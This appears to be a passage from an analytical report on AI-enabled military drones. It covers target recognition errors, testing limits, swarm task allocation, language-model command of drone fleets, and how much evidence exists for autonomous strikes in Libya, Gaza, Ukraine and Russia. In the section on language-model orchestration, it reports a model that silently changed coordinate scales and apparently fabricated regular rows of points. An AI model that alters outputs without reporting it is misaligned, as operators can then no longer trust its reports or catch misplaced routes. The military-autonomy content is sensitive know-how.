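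Viewpoint affects recognition because a vehicle's roof looks different from its side, and because the vehicle looks smaller from farther away. With a camera whose view is 60 degrees wide and a network that receives pictures 640 pixels across, the size Shuvo and colleagues used, a 7-metre tank seen from the side is about 39 pixels long at 100 metres and only 4 at 1 kilometre. A longer lens would enlarge the tank in the picture, but the drone would see less of the ground at once.

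Recognition models perform worse on aerial views than on ground views, but the measured gap varies. In *CrossVL* (2026), a standard model scored 8.6 points lower on aerial views, and better training reduced the gap to 6.7 points. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that two older detectors performed 30 and 50 percent worse on aerial datasets than on ground-level ones. Those datasets also differ in other ways, so these losses probably overstate the effect of viewpoint.

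Bad weather and poor light remove detail from pictures. *LiG-DETR* (2026) tested detectors on drone pictures taken in sun, dusk, fog, night and rain, none of which were included in training. The best detector's average score was 29.1 percent, with 57.1 percent for large objects and 16.5 percent for small ones. The detectors in *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) scored 36 to 38 percent on real drone pictures of haze, dense fog and snow. Fog caused false alarms as well as misses, because blurred background structures looked like targets.

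Thermal cameras work in the dark, but the software that interprets their images is also sensitive to changes in camera and scenery. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) trained networks to spot flying drones in infrared pictures. On one set of test pictures, 3 percent of a network's detections were false when it had trained on the same collection, and up to 76 percent were false when it had trained on another. These figures don't carry over directly to spotting a truck on the ground, which is a different task, but they show that a low rate of false alarms in one test may not hold under other conditions.

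Researchers have measured the effect of season less well. Panev and colleagues varied the season and weather in their artificial pictures, but compared only types of scene. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) uses fixed cameras to film the same places in summer and winter, so vegetation is the main difference, but it too concerns spotting drones, not vehicles.

Camouflage makes a network much less accurate if it has never trained on camouflaged targets. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types. Average precision was 86.6 percent on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 percent on camouflaged ones. Precision on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9 percent when they added training pictures in which an image generator had painted camouflage onto the vehicles. The photographs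 were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, and the difficulty was telling similar types apart. From a drone, the software might fail to detect the vehicle at all.

According to CSIS, AI software in Ukraine counters camouflage and decoys that can deceive the human eye, but CSIS gives no recognition error rates to support this. The claim is compatible with the results from Stein and colleagues, who did not compare the detector with people. Better image recognition can't fully solve the problem of decoys. If a dummy looks exactly like a tank, a network that outputs "tank" has classified the picture correctly, but the drone still attacks the wrong target.

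Larger models that can process both pictures and text also make mistakes of this kind. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) used three of them in a simulated defence against hostile drones, with civilian drones as decoys. Every model confused hostile and civilian drones at least once. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a quadcopter's propeller guards as a reason for treating it as hostile, although civilian drones have them too. All three models were small or fast versions, so the result is weak evidence of how the best models available now would perform.

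### What testing can establish

Testers can find out which of two detectors performs better on the same pictures and identify weaknesses that developers may then correct. If a detector wrongly flags none of *n* civilian vehicles, they can also be about 95 percent confident that its true rate of false alarms is below 3/*n*. Showing that this rate is below 0.1 percent would therefore take about 3,000 civilian vehicles without a mistake. At a rate of 0.1 percent, about 5 percent of alarms would be wrong in the example with 490 civilian vehicles, if the detector still found 95 percent of the military ones.

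This limit holds only for conditions that the test vehicles represent. Three thousand frames of the same ten trucks do not amount to 3,000 separate tests, and a summer test gives little evidence of how the software will perform in snow. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) explains that developers commonly split one collection of data at random, training on one part and testing on the other. The test pictures then resemble the training pictures much more closely than pictures from a new battlefield would, which hides the problem.

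Shuvo and colleagues altered KIIT-MiTA's ordinary photographs to imitate night vision, thermal imaging and light fog, and trained a separate network on each version. Average precision stayed between 60 and 70 percent. The results show that a network can learn from altered pictures, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence of how a network trained in clear daylight would perform at night.

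Realistic test data is hard to get. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, a set of recommendations on testing military AI, calls for data collected in conditions as close as possible to actual use. It acknowledges that testers have limited opportunities to collect pictures of military targets and that adversaries try to stop them, so they may have to add artificial data. Even civilian researchers lack large, well-labelled collections covering different weather and vehicle types, according to *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026).

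Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that simulations and formal methods (mathematical checks of how software behaves) can only partly assess AI systems. The organisation campaigns for new restrictions, but the technical point is sound. Enemies also change their equipment and tactics in response to a weapon, and CSIS says recognition models need continuous updates from the field to stay accurate. Each update changes the software, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

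Armies almost never publish recognition error rates from combat, partly for secrecy. Breaking Defense reports that Ukraine has retrained publicly available models on its own front-line data. Detailed error rates would help Russia work out when those models fail. Many errors also go unrecorded, because nobody counts the targets a drone flew past without detecting, and a jammed drone can't send back its last pictures to show what it hit.

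Companies and units publish hit rates, but a front-line commander who tested Ukrainian AI drones reported mixed results, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate*. When a pilot has marked the target, a hit rate measures steering, not recognition. Hit rates also can't show whether machines would spare more civilians than soldiers do, because that would require knowing how often each attacks the wrong target under similar conditions.

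## How drones in a group divide tasks and coordinate

A single drone can run navigation and recognition software, but a group also needs software to prevent collisions and assign tasks to its members. Roboticists developed most of these methods for civilian uses such as search and rescue, warehouse logistics and environmental monitoring.

### Central and distributed coordination

In central coordination, one computer collects every drone's position and condition, plans for the whole group and sends each drone its orders. The computer may be on the ground or on a lead drone. Because it has all the information, it can compare complete plans and pick the most efficient or the fastest. Central methods come close to the best possible assignment of tasks but need reliable communication, according to *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025).

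A swarm in the strict sense uses distributed coordination. Each drone decides from its own sensors and its neighbours' messages, so the drones hold different and partly outdated information. Lott and Honary (2026) warn in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* that robots may therefore claim the same task, repeat each other's work or take longer routes than necessary.

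| What fails | Central coordination | Distributed coordination |
|---|---|---|
| One drone | The computer reassigns its tasks once it notices the loss | Neighbours take over its tasks, if they notice the loss and agree on who does what |
| One drone's link | That drone gets no new orders and can only finish its last one or follow a preset fallback | That drone keeps deciding, but on outdated information |
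| The coordinating computer | The whole group stops receiving orders | No such computer exists |

Some systems combine central planning with decisions by individual robots. In *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment*, a central planner gives each robot a cluster of tasks, and the robot then chooses among them itself.

A system's label can also be misleading. *Swarm Choreography Made Simple* (2026) presents a method for distributed coordination, in which each drone uses data only from its two nearest neighbours. When the researchers tested it in flight on five small drones, hardware limits led them to run the calculations for all five on one ground computer, so the coordination would have failed if that computer had.

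### Spacing, maps and tasks

The simplest way to keep a group of drones together is to imitate a flock of birds. Each drone moves away from neighbours that are too close, moves back towards the group if it strays, and matches its neighbours' direction. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) describes outdoor tests of flocking near Bordeaux. In some flights, an extra drone headed for the middle of the flock. A separate control system handled take-off and landing and kept the drones inside the permitted area.

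Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) use a stricter method in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*. Every half second, each drone calculates and broadcasts a box containing all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds. If a drone receives a box that overlaps its own, it brakes and hovers. The box must allow for errors in satellite positioning, so drones with a poor estimate of their own position have to fly farther apart.

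Drones that can sense one another can keep their spacing without exchanging messages. *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026) describes a swarm that did this with laser scanners. Radio jamming would not stop such a group from flying together, but its members can't tell one another what they have found or what they plan to do.

To divide a search, the drones need some kind of shared map. Each drone marks the ground it has searched and the objects it has detected, and sends the changes to the others so that they don't search the same field twice. These short updates take far less radio capacity than video. However, the drones' maps have to line up. If a drone's estimate of its position has drifted by 50 metres, everything it reports will be about 50 metres out of place, and an object that two drones have seen may appear on the map twice.

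Robots often divide up tasks by holding a kind of auction. Each robot calculates how much of a resource, such as flight time or battery charge, it would need for a task and sends this figure as its bid. The lowest bid wins. According to *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (2022), one robot may act as auctioneer, or the robots may choose the winner together. An auctioneer can also monitor whether the winner finishes the task, which gives the group some protection if a robot fails.

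The standard method for dividing tasks without an auctioneer is the Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm. Each robot alternates between picking the set of tasks that suits it best and exchanging messages with nearby robots to resolve conflicting claims, as *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) explains. A robot that loses a bid moves on to the next best task in its set, according to *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026). The robots eventually reach an assignment without conflicts, as long as enough messages get through.

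### An example with three drones

Suppose drones A, B and C have to photograph three sites. They return to base after each site, so visiting two sites takes a drone the sum of the two flight times. The drones use these flight times as bids, which the table shows in minutes.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Drone B | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Drone C | 8 | 6 | 5 |

Each drone first bids for the site that is its shortest flight. A and B both bid for site 1, and A wins with 2 minutes against B's 3. C is the only bidder for site 3 and wins it with 5 minutes. B then bids 7 minutes for site 2, its next shortest flight, and gets it. The drones fly for 14 minutes in total, and the last one is back after 7.

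A central computer could compare all six ways of pairing the drones with the sites. The best one sends A to site 2 and B to site 1, for a total of 12 minutes, with the last drone back after 5. Moving A off its quickest site saves B more time than it adds for A. Simple bidding misses this plan because each drone's bids are based only on its own times. More elaborate auctions can find it, but they usually need more messages.

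Now suppose C breaks down before any drone takes off. If A and B bid only for C's site, B wins it with a bid of 8 minutes against A's 9. B then has two sites to visit, while A finishes after 2 minutes. If they bid again for all three sites, A wins sites 1 and 2, and B wins site 3.

| Situation | A visits | B visits | C visits | Total minutes | Last drone back after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple bidding | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | 14 | 7 |
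| Best central plan | Site 2 | Site 1 | Site 3 | 12 | 5 |
| C lost, new bids for site 3 only | Site 1 | Sites 2 and 3 | – | 17 | 15 |
| C lost, new bids for all sites | Sites 1 and 2 | Site 3 | – | 14 | 8 |

Bidding again for every task gives a much better result here, but it takes more messages and can reassign drones that still work, such as B, which no longer goes to site 2.

Lost messages cause other problems. If A's bid for site 1 never reaches B, both drones fly there and site 2 goes unvisited, at least for a while. If C goes silent, A and B can't tell whether it has crashed or only its radio has failed. If they take over site 3 while C is still working, two drones will do the same job.

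Lott and Honary compared six distributed methods for dividing tasks when messages are lost, in simulation only. In most of their tests, four robots had to visit ten places on a grid while the program dropped messages at random, in bursts or according to distance. When the robots had to settle the whole plan before moving, two methods gave stable results in every condition, but three others became unreliable as communication got worse. One of those three had the shortest mission times, but one of the stable methods took only about 1 percent longer. With perfect communication, that stable method needed 5 milliseconds of computing, compared with 1.3 seconds for the method with the shortest mission times. Distributed methods can therefore sometimes cope with lost messages without losing much efficiency.

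### Responsibility for the division of tasks

In the example, a person chose the three sites, but nobody chose which drone went to which site or decided that B should switch to site 3 after C failed. The flight times, the bidding rule and the messages that happened to arrive determined both. People still influenced these results, because developers wrote the rule, someone decided to base the bids on flight time, and an operator gave the group its tasks.

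Which drone takes which target hardly matters for photographs but could matter for strikes, because the drones might carry different warheads or arrive at different times, and the expected harm to civilians can depend on both. An operator who approved the targets but let the drones divide them up would have to judge that harm for every drone that might strike each target. The Pentagon could still class such a system as semi-autonomous, unless the drones could add targets to the list themselves.

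Automatic division of tasks also makes mistakes harder to investigate. To explain why drone B went to site 3, an investigator would need the bids and a record of which messages reached which drone. With one-way attack drones, this evidence survives only if the drones transmit it before impact.

### Why large groups are harder to coordinate

A group of *n* drones has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, because each drone can link with *n* − 1 others and each link joins two drones. Ten drones have 45 possible links, and 100 drones have 4,950, or 110 times as many.

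One broadcast can reach every drone in range, so a drone doesn't have to send a separate message to each of the others. But the drones share a radio channel, and those that transmit at the same moment can interfere with each other. If 100 drones each broadcast twice a second, as in Phillips and colleagues' system, they send 200 messages a second, and the group has to receive 19,800 copies.

Phillips and colleagues found that with only eight drones, each drone received on average about 60 percent of the messages it should have. They calculated that the drones' small onboard computers could handle collision checks for a group of up to 3,968 drones, but that the radio network would fail long before the group got that big.

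Repeating a message makes it more likely to get through. If 40 percent of messages get lost and each loss is independent, the chance of losing five in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. But a jammer or an overloaded channel tends to block several messages in succession, so the real risk could be much higher.

Another solution is for each drone to communicate only with its nearest neighbours. If each drone links to two neighbours, 100 drones need at most 200 links. Updates then have to pass from drone to drone, and until they arrive, drones at opposite ends of the group act on different information.

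Central coordination avoids these disagreements but scales poorly. *Multi-Robot System for Cooperative Exploration in Unknown Environments* (2025) reports that communication and computation become harder for central planners as the area and the number of robots grow, so plans take longer to reach the robots. There are about 3.6 million ways to divide ten tasks among ten drones, one each. Algorithms can find the best one without checking them all, but the problem gets much harder when each drone has to visit several places and the planner must also choose the order.

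Even with perfect coordination, extra drones may save little time. Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues (2026), in *UAV-SwarmAgent*, simulated searches of areas about 1.4 kilometres across for a house fire, using one to five drones from a single base. With *N* drones, the flight took roughly 332 + 174/*N* seconds. The drones could divide only the 174 seconds among themselves, because each still had to fly from the base to the search area and back. Adding a second drone saved about 87 seconds, but adding a fifth saved only about 9. A larger search area would leave more work to divide, so the exact figures apply only to this set-up.

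### Flights and demonstrations

Most swarm research is done entirely on computers or in laboratories. Phillips and colleagues examined 330 recent papers from four robotics and control conferences and found that only 8 percent included any outdoor experiments and only 1 percent had experiments with more than three drones. Indoors, researchers avoid two of the main difficulties because they can track every drone precisely with a motion-capture system and connect them all by Wi-Fi.

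*Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) reports flights of 15 tiny drones indoors with motion capture, but only four outdoors, where each drone had to carry its own computer and laser scanner. *SwarmNxt* (2026) reports flights in an indoor arena eight metres square. In all the research flights compared in the table, people set the task and software steered the drones.

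| Flight | Drones | Setting | Further human direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues | 8 | Outdoors | Ground station ordered the test collisions and told the drones when to resume | Drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds ahead |
| *Communication-Free Collective Navigation* | 5 | Indoors and outdoors | None reported | Drones stayed together and avoided obstacles, in one trial per setting |
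| *Swarm Choreography Made Simple* | 5 | Football field in light wind | None reported, but a ground computer steered every drone | Drones flew in fixed and changing formations |
| *SwarmNxt* | 6 | Indoors, with motion capture | None reported | Drones kept a safe distance from one another for two minutes |

Military demonstrations resemble the intended use more closely, but public accounts of them are less detailed. The most notable took place in January 2026 at Camp Blanding in Florida and was an early test for Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project on AI-enabled ways of fighting. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, reports that one operator commanded three armed drones, which destroyed three separate targets. An official told DefenseScoop (2026) that the drones were three different FPV types, shared a communication system, and struck almost simultaneously.

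Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) adds a fourth drone, which led the other three. It also gives two different accounts of who chose the targets. The narrator of a Pentagon video said the leader drone would identify what to hit, whereas Auterion said the human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software. Auterion's account is more specific about this test, and the narrator may have been describing the longer-term aim. One success on a test range is weak evidence of how often such an attack would work under jamming.

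In June 2026, Australian, British and American soldiers tested drone swarms on Salisbury Plain in England. A soldier told the Australian Department of Defence (2026) that the drones would fly to a location and use "pretty simple" AI software to divide up the sector. The department also says the drones autonomously picked out targets in woodland, but it doesn't say how often they were right. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes swarms as large groups of drones working together, a looser definition than roboticists use.

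Other demonstrations were unarmed or defensive. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a Swedish video from January 2025 in which ten quadcopters send pictures of snowy forest to operators on the ground. Lockheed Martin says in *T-REX Demo* that one operator managed a group of drones forming a barrier against another swarm, and that the barrier still worked after two drones temporarily lost their connection. Distributed coordination should let a swarm keep working through such losses, but the only evidence that this one did is the company's own account.

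None of the flights with published numbers involved more than 15 drones. Light shows use hundreds or thousands, but those drones normally follow paths planned in advance, so a show is more like a mass launch than a swarm.

### Giving orders in ordinary language

An operator with ten drones has no time to enter a route for each one, so developers are trying to use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to split a general order into separate tasks. Speech-recognition software first turns a spoken order into text. The language model then works out the tasks, places and conditions, and either the model or ordinary planning software assigns the tasks to the drones. As the drones report back, the system can revise the plan.

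In January 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and its partners announced a contest with up to $100 million in prizes for "orchestrator" software, which must turn voice, text and touch commands into instructions for a mixed fleet (DIU, 2026). Breaking Defense gives a sample order to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI are among the competitors, according to a Bloomberg report cited by DroneDJ (2026). On 19 November, the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced and that it would publish the results after the contest (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). There is therefore no public measure yet of how well the entries work.

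The contest rules also require the software to show operators realistically whether they can reach the drones, to prevent "false assumptions of control". Operators could make that mistake if a language model generated a fluent confirmation of an order that no drone had received.

More is known about errors in simulation. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models could command ten simulated drones, with ten attempts at each task. The table shows the success rates for four of the models.

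| Task | GPT-5.2 | GLM 4.7 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover an area, with a planning tool | 20% | 100% | 60% | 70% |
| Form a star without colliding | 60% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Read sensors and decide whether to water a field | 40% | 90% | 30% | 50% |

In the first task, GPT-5.2 often got the drones to the right places but failed to land them and switch them off. Its drones also collided three times in the ten attempts to form a star. In the watering task, the models had to apply a simple rule: water if the average humidity was at or below 57 percent or the average temperature was at least 30°C. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 collected all the readings in nine of ten attempts but made the right decision in only four. GPT-5.2 watered too often and DeepSeek V3.2 too rarely. Following a military order to wait unless something happens requires the same ability to apply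 a stated condition.

Newer models have since replaced these, and ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. Sautenkov and colleagues used more recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, and their simulated drones found the incident in 244 of 255 missions. However, their language models had an easier task. The model read one written sentence and marked places to inspect on an aerial picture, and fixed software then divided those places among one to five drones. The researchers chose this arrangement because a model in an earlier version had changed the scale of the coordinates without reporting it, which shifted every route. Their software also rejects some suspiciously regular rows of points, on the assumption that the model made them up.

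Despite the high success rate, the drones raised many false alarms. They sent back a median of 37 pictures per mission, and in a typical wildfire search only 57 percent of the pictures showed the fire. In 5 of the 11 failed missions, the model had marked no place near the incident. In the other 6, a drone flew over the incident but the recognition software missed it.

Neither study tested spoken orders, which add the risk that the software mishears a word or number. Sautenkov and colleagues' system shows the operator the marked places before the drones leave, which gives the operator a chance to catch a misplaced route. The researchers have not yet tested whether operators would notice one.

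## What has been used in combat, and how good the evidence is

Researchers who test drones on a range or in simulation usually record what the software and the people each did, but armies almost never publish such a record for strikes in a war. The people who know most about those strikes serve in one of the armies or sell it weapons, and a one-way attack drone destroys much of the evidence when it explodes. Claims about AI drones in combat therefore range from well supported to little more than guesses, and readers can rarely tell which from the headline.

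### How to test a report

Four questions help: which functions the software performed, who says so, what physical or video evidence exists, and whether a person approved the strike.

Journalists use "AI drone" for a drone that navigates by matching pictures to a map, one that follows a truck a pilot has marked, and one that picks its own target. Only the last kind is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

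Almost everyone who makes claims about autonomous drones in combat has something to gain from them. Ukrainian officials have reason to present Russian drones as indiscriminate. Companies have reason to advertise autonomy, or to deny it once it brings bad publicity. Several articles may repeat one person's statement, so counting original sources is more reliable than counting articles.

Physical evidence is more reliable, but each kind answers only part of the question.

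| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the strike | That a drone hit something, and sometimes that software was tracking it | Whether a person chose the target |
| Wreckage | Which cameras, computers and radios the drone carried | What the software did on that flight |
| Software recovered from a drone | Which functions it could perform | Which of them it used in a given strike |
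| Flight log with the commands received | What the drone did and what people told it to do | Little, if the log is complete and genuine |

Almost all the public evidence is of the first two kinds. A lost radio link doesn't show that software chose the target either, since a planner or pilot may have chosen it beforehand.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most often cited case comes from Libya's civil war. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), whose independent members report to a UN sanctions committee, described an offensive that began in March 2020. Forces loyal to the government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a quadcopter loitering munition from the Turkish company STM.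 According to the panel, these weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

This is weaker evidence of an autonomous attack than it seems. The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary remotely piloted aircraft carried out any particular attack. The sentence on data connections describes how the weapons were set up, but the panel gives no date, place or target for a strike in which one operated that way. An operator can also fly the Kargu-2 manually (KPBS, 2021).

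The panel based its account of the campaign on confidential military contacts, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank publications, its own analysis and social media commentary. It doesn't say which of these supports the claim about autonomy. The evidence that the weapon was in Libya is firmer. The panel lists the Kargu-2 among Turkey's violations of the arms embargo, gives 27 May 2020 as the date it was identified, and covers it in a separate annex.

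The panel also does not report that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. A news article in the ICRC's online casebook makes this point, but it also interprets the panel as saying that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. In the panel's text, those casualties are Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems. The panel adds in the same sentence that the losses continued even when crews used the systems in a passive mode to avoid jamming, which makes sense only for equipment.

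STM denied that its drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). Yet KPBS reports that the drone purportedly uses machine learning and real-time image processing against its targets. Both accounts could be true if the software only follows a target that an operator has picked. The United Nations declined to comment on the panel's findings, according to a New York Times article in the AI Incident Database.

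The panel's list of embargo violations also includes a Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for radars. The entry is dated 6 April 2020 and names no country as responsible. The Harpy undoubtedly finds its own targets, which is uncertain for the Kargu-2. But the list records transfers of weapons, so it doesn't show that anyone in Libya launched one.

### The drone group over Gaza

In 2021 Israeli military officials told local media that they had used a swarm of small drones to locate, identify and attack militants in Gaza. *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a 2025 Wall Street Journal report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, mentions the statement but does not give the number of drones or explain how they shared information or who approved the targets. The description would fit either a true swarm or a few drones under one operator that found targets for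 other weapons to hit.

The Israeli military appears not to have talked about swarms since, and it declined to comment to the newspaper. Some drone experts take the silence as a sign of technical trouble, which is possible, but militaries also keep quiet about technology that works.

### Target lock in Ukraine

The best-documented and most limited use of AI aboard attack drones is terminal guidance, often called target lock, in which a pilot marks a target and the drone steers itself towards it in the last part of its flight. Russia and Ukraine have both worked on such drones since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

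The evidence for regular use comes from several sources. The Fourth Law, whose guidance module CSIS saw demonstrated, gave battlefield footage of the module to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-run outlet. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, a summary of New York Times reporting, describes the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture backed by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt that can still hit a target it has been pointed at after jamming has cut off its pilot. Cheaper modules from NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian start-up, give ordinary FPV drones the same ability. Ukrainian soldiers and independent analysts have also described target lock, so the evidence doesn't come only from the makers.

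The makers' footage is weaker evidence of how well the technology works, because the companies choose which strikes to release. The footage also can't show how often the software needed to take over. But in all these accounts, a person picks the target before the software finishes the attack.

How quickly the technology spread is less certain. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither Ukraine nor Russia was yet fielding AI drones at scale (Business Insider, *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*). Accounts from 2026 describe the software as common, and Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that both countries use AI-powered drones. The 2025 and 2026 accounts are compatible if use grew quickly in between.

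### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bases for Russian strategic bombers with 117 FPV drones that its agents had placed deep inside Russia. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* explains that Ukrainian pilots flew the drones remotely, and that onboard software took over if the signal lagged or failed. Developers had trained the software on pictures of bombers to recognise the points to hit. When the camera's view matched the target, the drone accelerated into it.

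Ukraine's security service claims that the drones hit 41 aircraft. By conservative counts, they destroyed a dozen or more. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a drone can hit an aircraft without destroying it. Nobody disputes that the strikes took place, but there is no public figure for how many of them the software completed.

The human role depends on how far the attack had progressed before each signal failed. If the pilot had already steered towards one bomber, the software only finished the attack. If the drone was still approaching the base, the software may have picked an aircraft. Even then, the drone could count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's rules, because planners had arguably selected the bombers on that airfield as a specific target group. Bombers parked on a military base are also about the easiest targets to recognise, because they have a distinctive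 shape and relatively few civilians are nearby.

Drones can each recognize targets without responding to one another, so Scientific American seems wrong to treat the ability to identify targets without continuous human steering as what makes a group of drones more than a mass launch. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) concludes that the drones in one attack did not operate as a collective, and attributes the result to 18 months of preparation, deception and timing.

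### Swarmer's software

The strongest public evidence of drones coordinating in combat is about software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. A Ukrainian officer told the Wall Street Journal that one drone unit had used it more than a hundred times. The officer usually flew three drones with it and said others had flown up to eight. The company had tested it with 25 drones and was preparing a test with more than 100. Ukrainian forces first used the software to lay mines, about a year before the report, and later used it against soldiers, equipment and infrastructure.

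In a typical mission, a reconnaissance drone and two drones with small bombs attack a trench. The operator gives them a zone to search and a command to engage when they find an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the other two, and the software determines which one drops its bombs and when. If one drone runs low on battery, the others adapt. Three people run the mission, compared with nine without the software.

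These drones exchange information and adjust to one another, so they meet the strict definition of a swarm even though there are few of them. But they drop bombs instead of crashing into the target, so they aren't one-way attack drones. The clearest case of a swarm in combat therefore involves a different kind of weapon from the one in most headlines about kamikaze swarms.

The newspaper's account doesn't make clear whether the operator approves a specific target or only a zone and a type of target. Swarmer says that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger, but its chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, also said, "You set the target and the drones do the rest." Under the Pentagon's definition, the system is semi-autonomous if the operator sees the trench on a screen and then orders the attack, but it is probably an autonomous weapon if the operator gives the order beforehand,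 to take effect when the drones find a target.

The evidence comes from one unnamed officer and the company, which has American investors and a product to sell. But the officer volunteered problems that an advertisement would leave out. At one stage the drones exchanged so much data that they overloaded their network, as one would expect from the research on larger groups, and the software made the drones more expensive.

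RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026) states that swarms have not been used on any meaningful scale in Ukraine. Robert Tollast, who wrote it, had earlier told the Wall Street Journal that Swarmer's operations fell short of what many would call a full swarm, which might consist of hundreds of drones. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a swarm, but the sources agree that the scale has been small. A hundred missions with three drones each come to about 300 flights, and Ukraine had built over 1.5 million drones the year before. Other units have used the software too, but even ten times as many flights would be a tiny part of the war.

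Militarnyi reached a similar judgement in August 2026. It says Styx, a Swarmer product, shows elements of real swarm behaviour, such as dividing reconnaissance and strike roles and reacting to losses, but only in small tactical groups. Newser mentions another Ukrainian product, Sine Engineering's Pasika, which lets one operator manage dozens of drones, though that alone doesn't make them a swarm.

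Russia launches Shaheds in large numbers, but Militarnyi found no public evidence that they divide targets among themselves, redistribute tasks after losses or reorganise an attack in flight. Some Russian decoys may relay signals during complex raids, which would be a step towards a swarm. From the ground, drones that follow a well-synchronised plan can look much like drones that coordinate, so a witness's description of a "swarm" is weak evidence that the drones were coordinating.

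### Russian drones with onboard AI

The V2U is a Russian attack drone that Ukraine's defence intelligence service took apart in 2025. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* says the drone's standout feature is its ability to search for and select targets. The drone carries a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer powerful enough to run image-recognition software. It also has a modem with a Ukrainian mobile-phone SIM card, which lets an operator take over and fly it like a first-person-view (FPV) drone.

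Public reporting rarely has better physical evidence than this, but it still doesn't show whether the V2U picks its own targets. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says that the camera and computer together *can* enable computer vision. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* is cautious even about navigation, saying that the drone presumably compares its camera's pictures with stored photographs of the terrain. The same hardware would suit a drone that picks its own targets, one that follows a target its operator has marked, or one that uses pictures only to find its way. Investigators would need the software to tell which of these the V2U is. Because the drone has a modem, an operator could also have directed any particular strike.

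Claims about the MS001, a modified Shahed, are similar. A Ukrainian military official described it as a "digital predator" that identifies targets on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Nvidia replied that it doesn't offer the Jetson Orin modules in Russia or design them for military purposes, and that it would cut off any distributor that violated export controls. Its reply doesn't establish what the computer did on the drone.

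More research on Russian systems of this kind had appeared by December 2026. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, summarises an investigation by the Ukrainian news site AIN and Molfar, an open-source intelligence firm. AIN and Molfar trace the work on autonomous guidance to 2023 and find that Russia now has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellites. Some designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator, and they run on cheap, widely available computers. These findings make it more plausible that Russia has autonomous weapons in the strict sense, but what some designs can do isn't evidence that one of them chose the target in a given attack.

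Many of the claims about Russian drones also trace back to Serhii Beskrestnov, known as "Flash", a Ukrainian specialist in radio and electronic warfare who now advises the president. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* relies on him for its statement that Russia uses drones that identify and strike targets without an operator and don't distinguish civilian from military targets. He knows the subject well and may have seen evidence that Ukraine keeps secret, but multiple articles that rely on him still amount to one source.

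### Civilian harm

Russian drones have killed and injured many civilians in Ukraine. In the following cases, the harm is well documented or at least reported, but software's role in it is unknown.

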